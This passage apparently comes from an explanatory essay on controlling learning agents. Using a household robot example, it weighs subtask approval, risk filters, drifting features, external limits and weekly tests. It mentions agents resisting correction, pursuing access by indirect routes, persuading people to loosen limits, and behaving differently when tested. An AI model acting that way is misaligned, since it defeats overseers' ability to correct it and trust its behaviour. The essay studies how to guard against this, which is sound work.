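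A fixed cost function can't drift, and neither the agent nor a careless user can alter it. But people can't correct it while the agent is running, which Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward is meant to allow. The comparison with aircraft also holds only if engineers can redesign the machine after a failure, and an agent able to resist correction could prevent that. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might resolve the objections.

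### Control over the search for new goals

The remaining proposals apply before a goal becomes a subtask. "Open-ended" systems keep producing new problems, designs or behaviour without a fixed end point. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity in these systems. People want open-ended systems because they produce things that nobody foresaw, but this also makes it hard to say in advance what to forbid. *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) likewise argues that constant change makes such systems difficult to predict and keep aligned.

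In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes a similar tension among human researchers. He says that managers who direct scientists too closely get only the results they expected, and that breakthroughs require "a very long leash". He nevertheless expects people to go on telling AI systems what to work on, as an adviser does with a doctoral student.

However, an agent can still set its own subtasks when people choose its main task. For example, a family can tell its robot to tidy up without knowing that the robot has set itself the subtask of learning to open locks.

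The family could require the robot to get approval for every new subtask. With 10,000 subtasks, 1% of them replaced each day, and five minutes for each review, this would take 8 hours and 20 minutes a day, or one full-time reviewer per robot. If one new subtask in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 95% of those, about two dangerous subtasks a year would still get through. The option keyboard makes review less reliable, because a chord can define a new subtask that nobody has reviewed, even if every key has been approved.

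Reviewing only the riskiest proposals would save time. A filter might pick out subtasks whose models predict a large change in money, access or the positions of people. If it selected 2% of proposals, the family would spend only ten minutes a day on reviews. But the filter would have to identify which unlabelled features represent money and access, and it would miss risks its designers hadn't thought of.

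Alternatively, the robot could ask when it is unsure, but agents don't necessarily learn to do this. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained models learned to ask which person the user meant when a contact's name was ambiguous.

Rejecting subtasks has the same drawback as penalising them, because subtasks that lead to keys by a less obvious route will remain. This can happen even if the robot doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

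### Whether limits hold while features change

An approved subtask can change if the feature it is based on changes. If feature 4,812 represented a door handle within reach when the family approved the subtask, it might later respond to any handle, including the one on the medicine cabinet.

The same problem affects a ban on a feature, a bound on it, or a guardrail that uses it. Designers could freeze the features that matter most for safety so that their meanings don't change. But the robot's other features would keep changing, and it could learn to affect the world in ways that the frozen features don't detect.

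Limits outside the agent are more reliable. If the bank refuses to release more than £50 a week, the limit holds whatever the robot has learned about money. A locked door, a restricted password and a cap on computing power work the same way. These limits are crude, because they also block good uses of money and access. They also depend on people, since a robot that can talk might persuade the family to raise the limit or buy something for it.

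Regular tests could make the limits inside the agent more dependable. Once a week, the family could leave the neighbours' key on the table and see what the robot does. If it takes the key, they could restore last week's saved copy and find out what changed. Nobody has to understand the features, and the robot loses at most a week of learning. The method works only if the robot behaves the same way during a test as at other times, and if everything it did that week can be undone.
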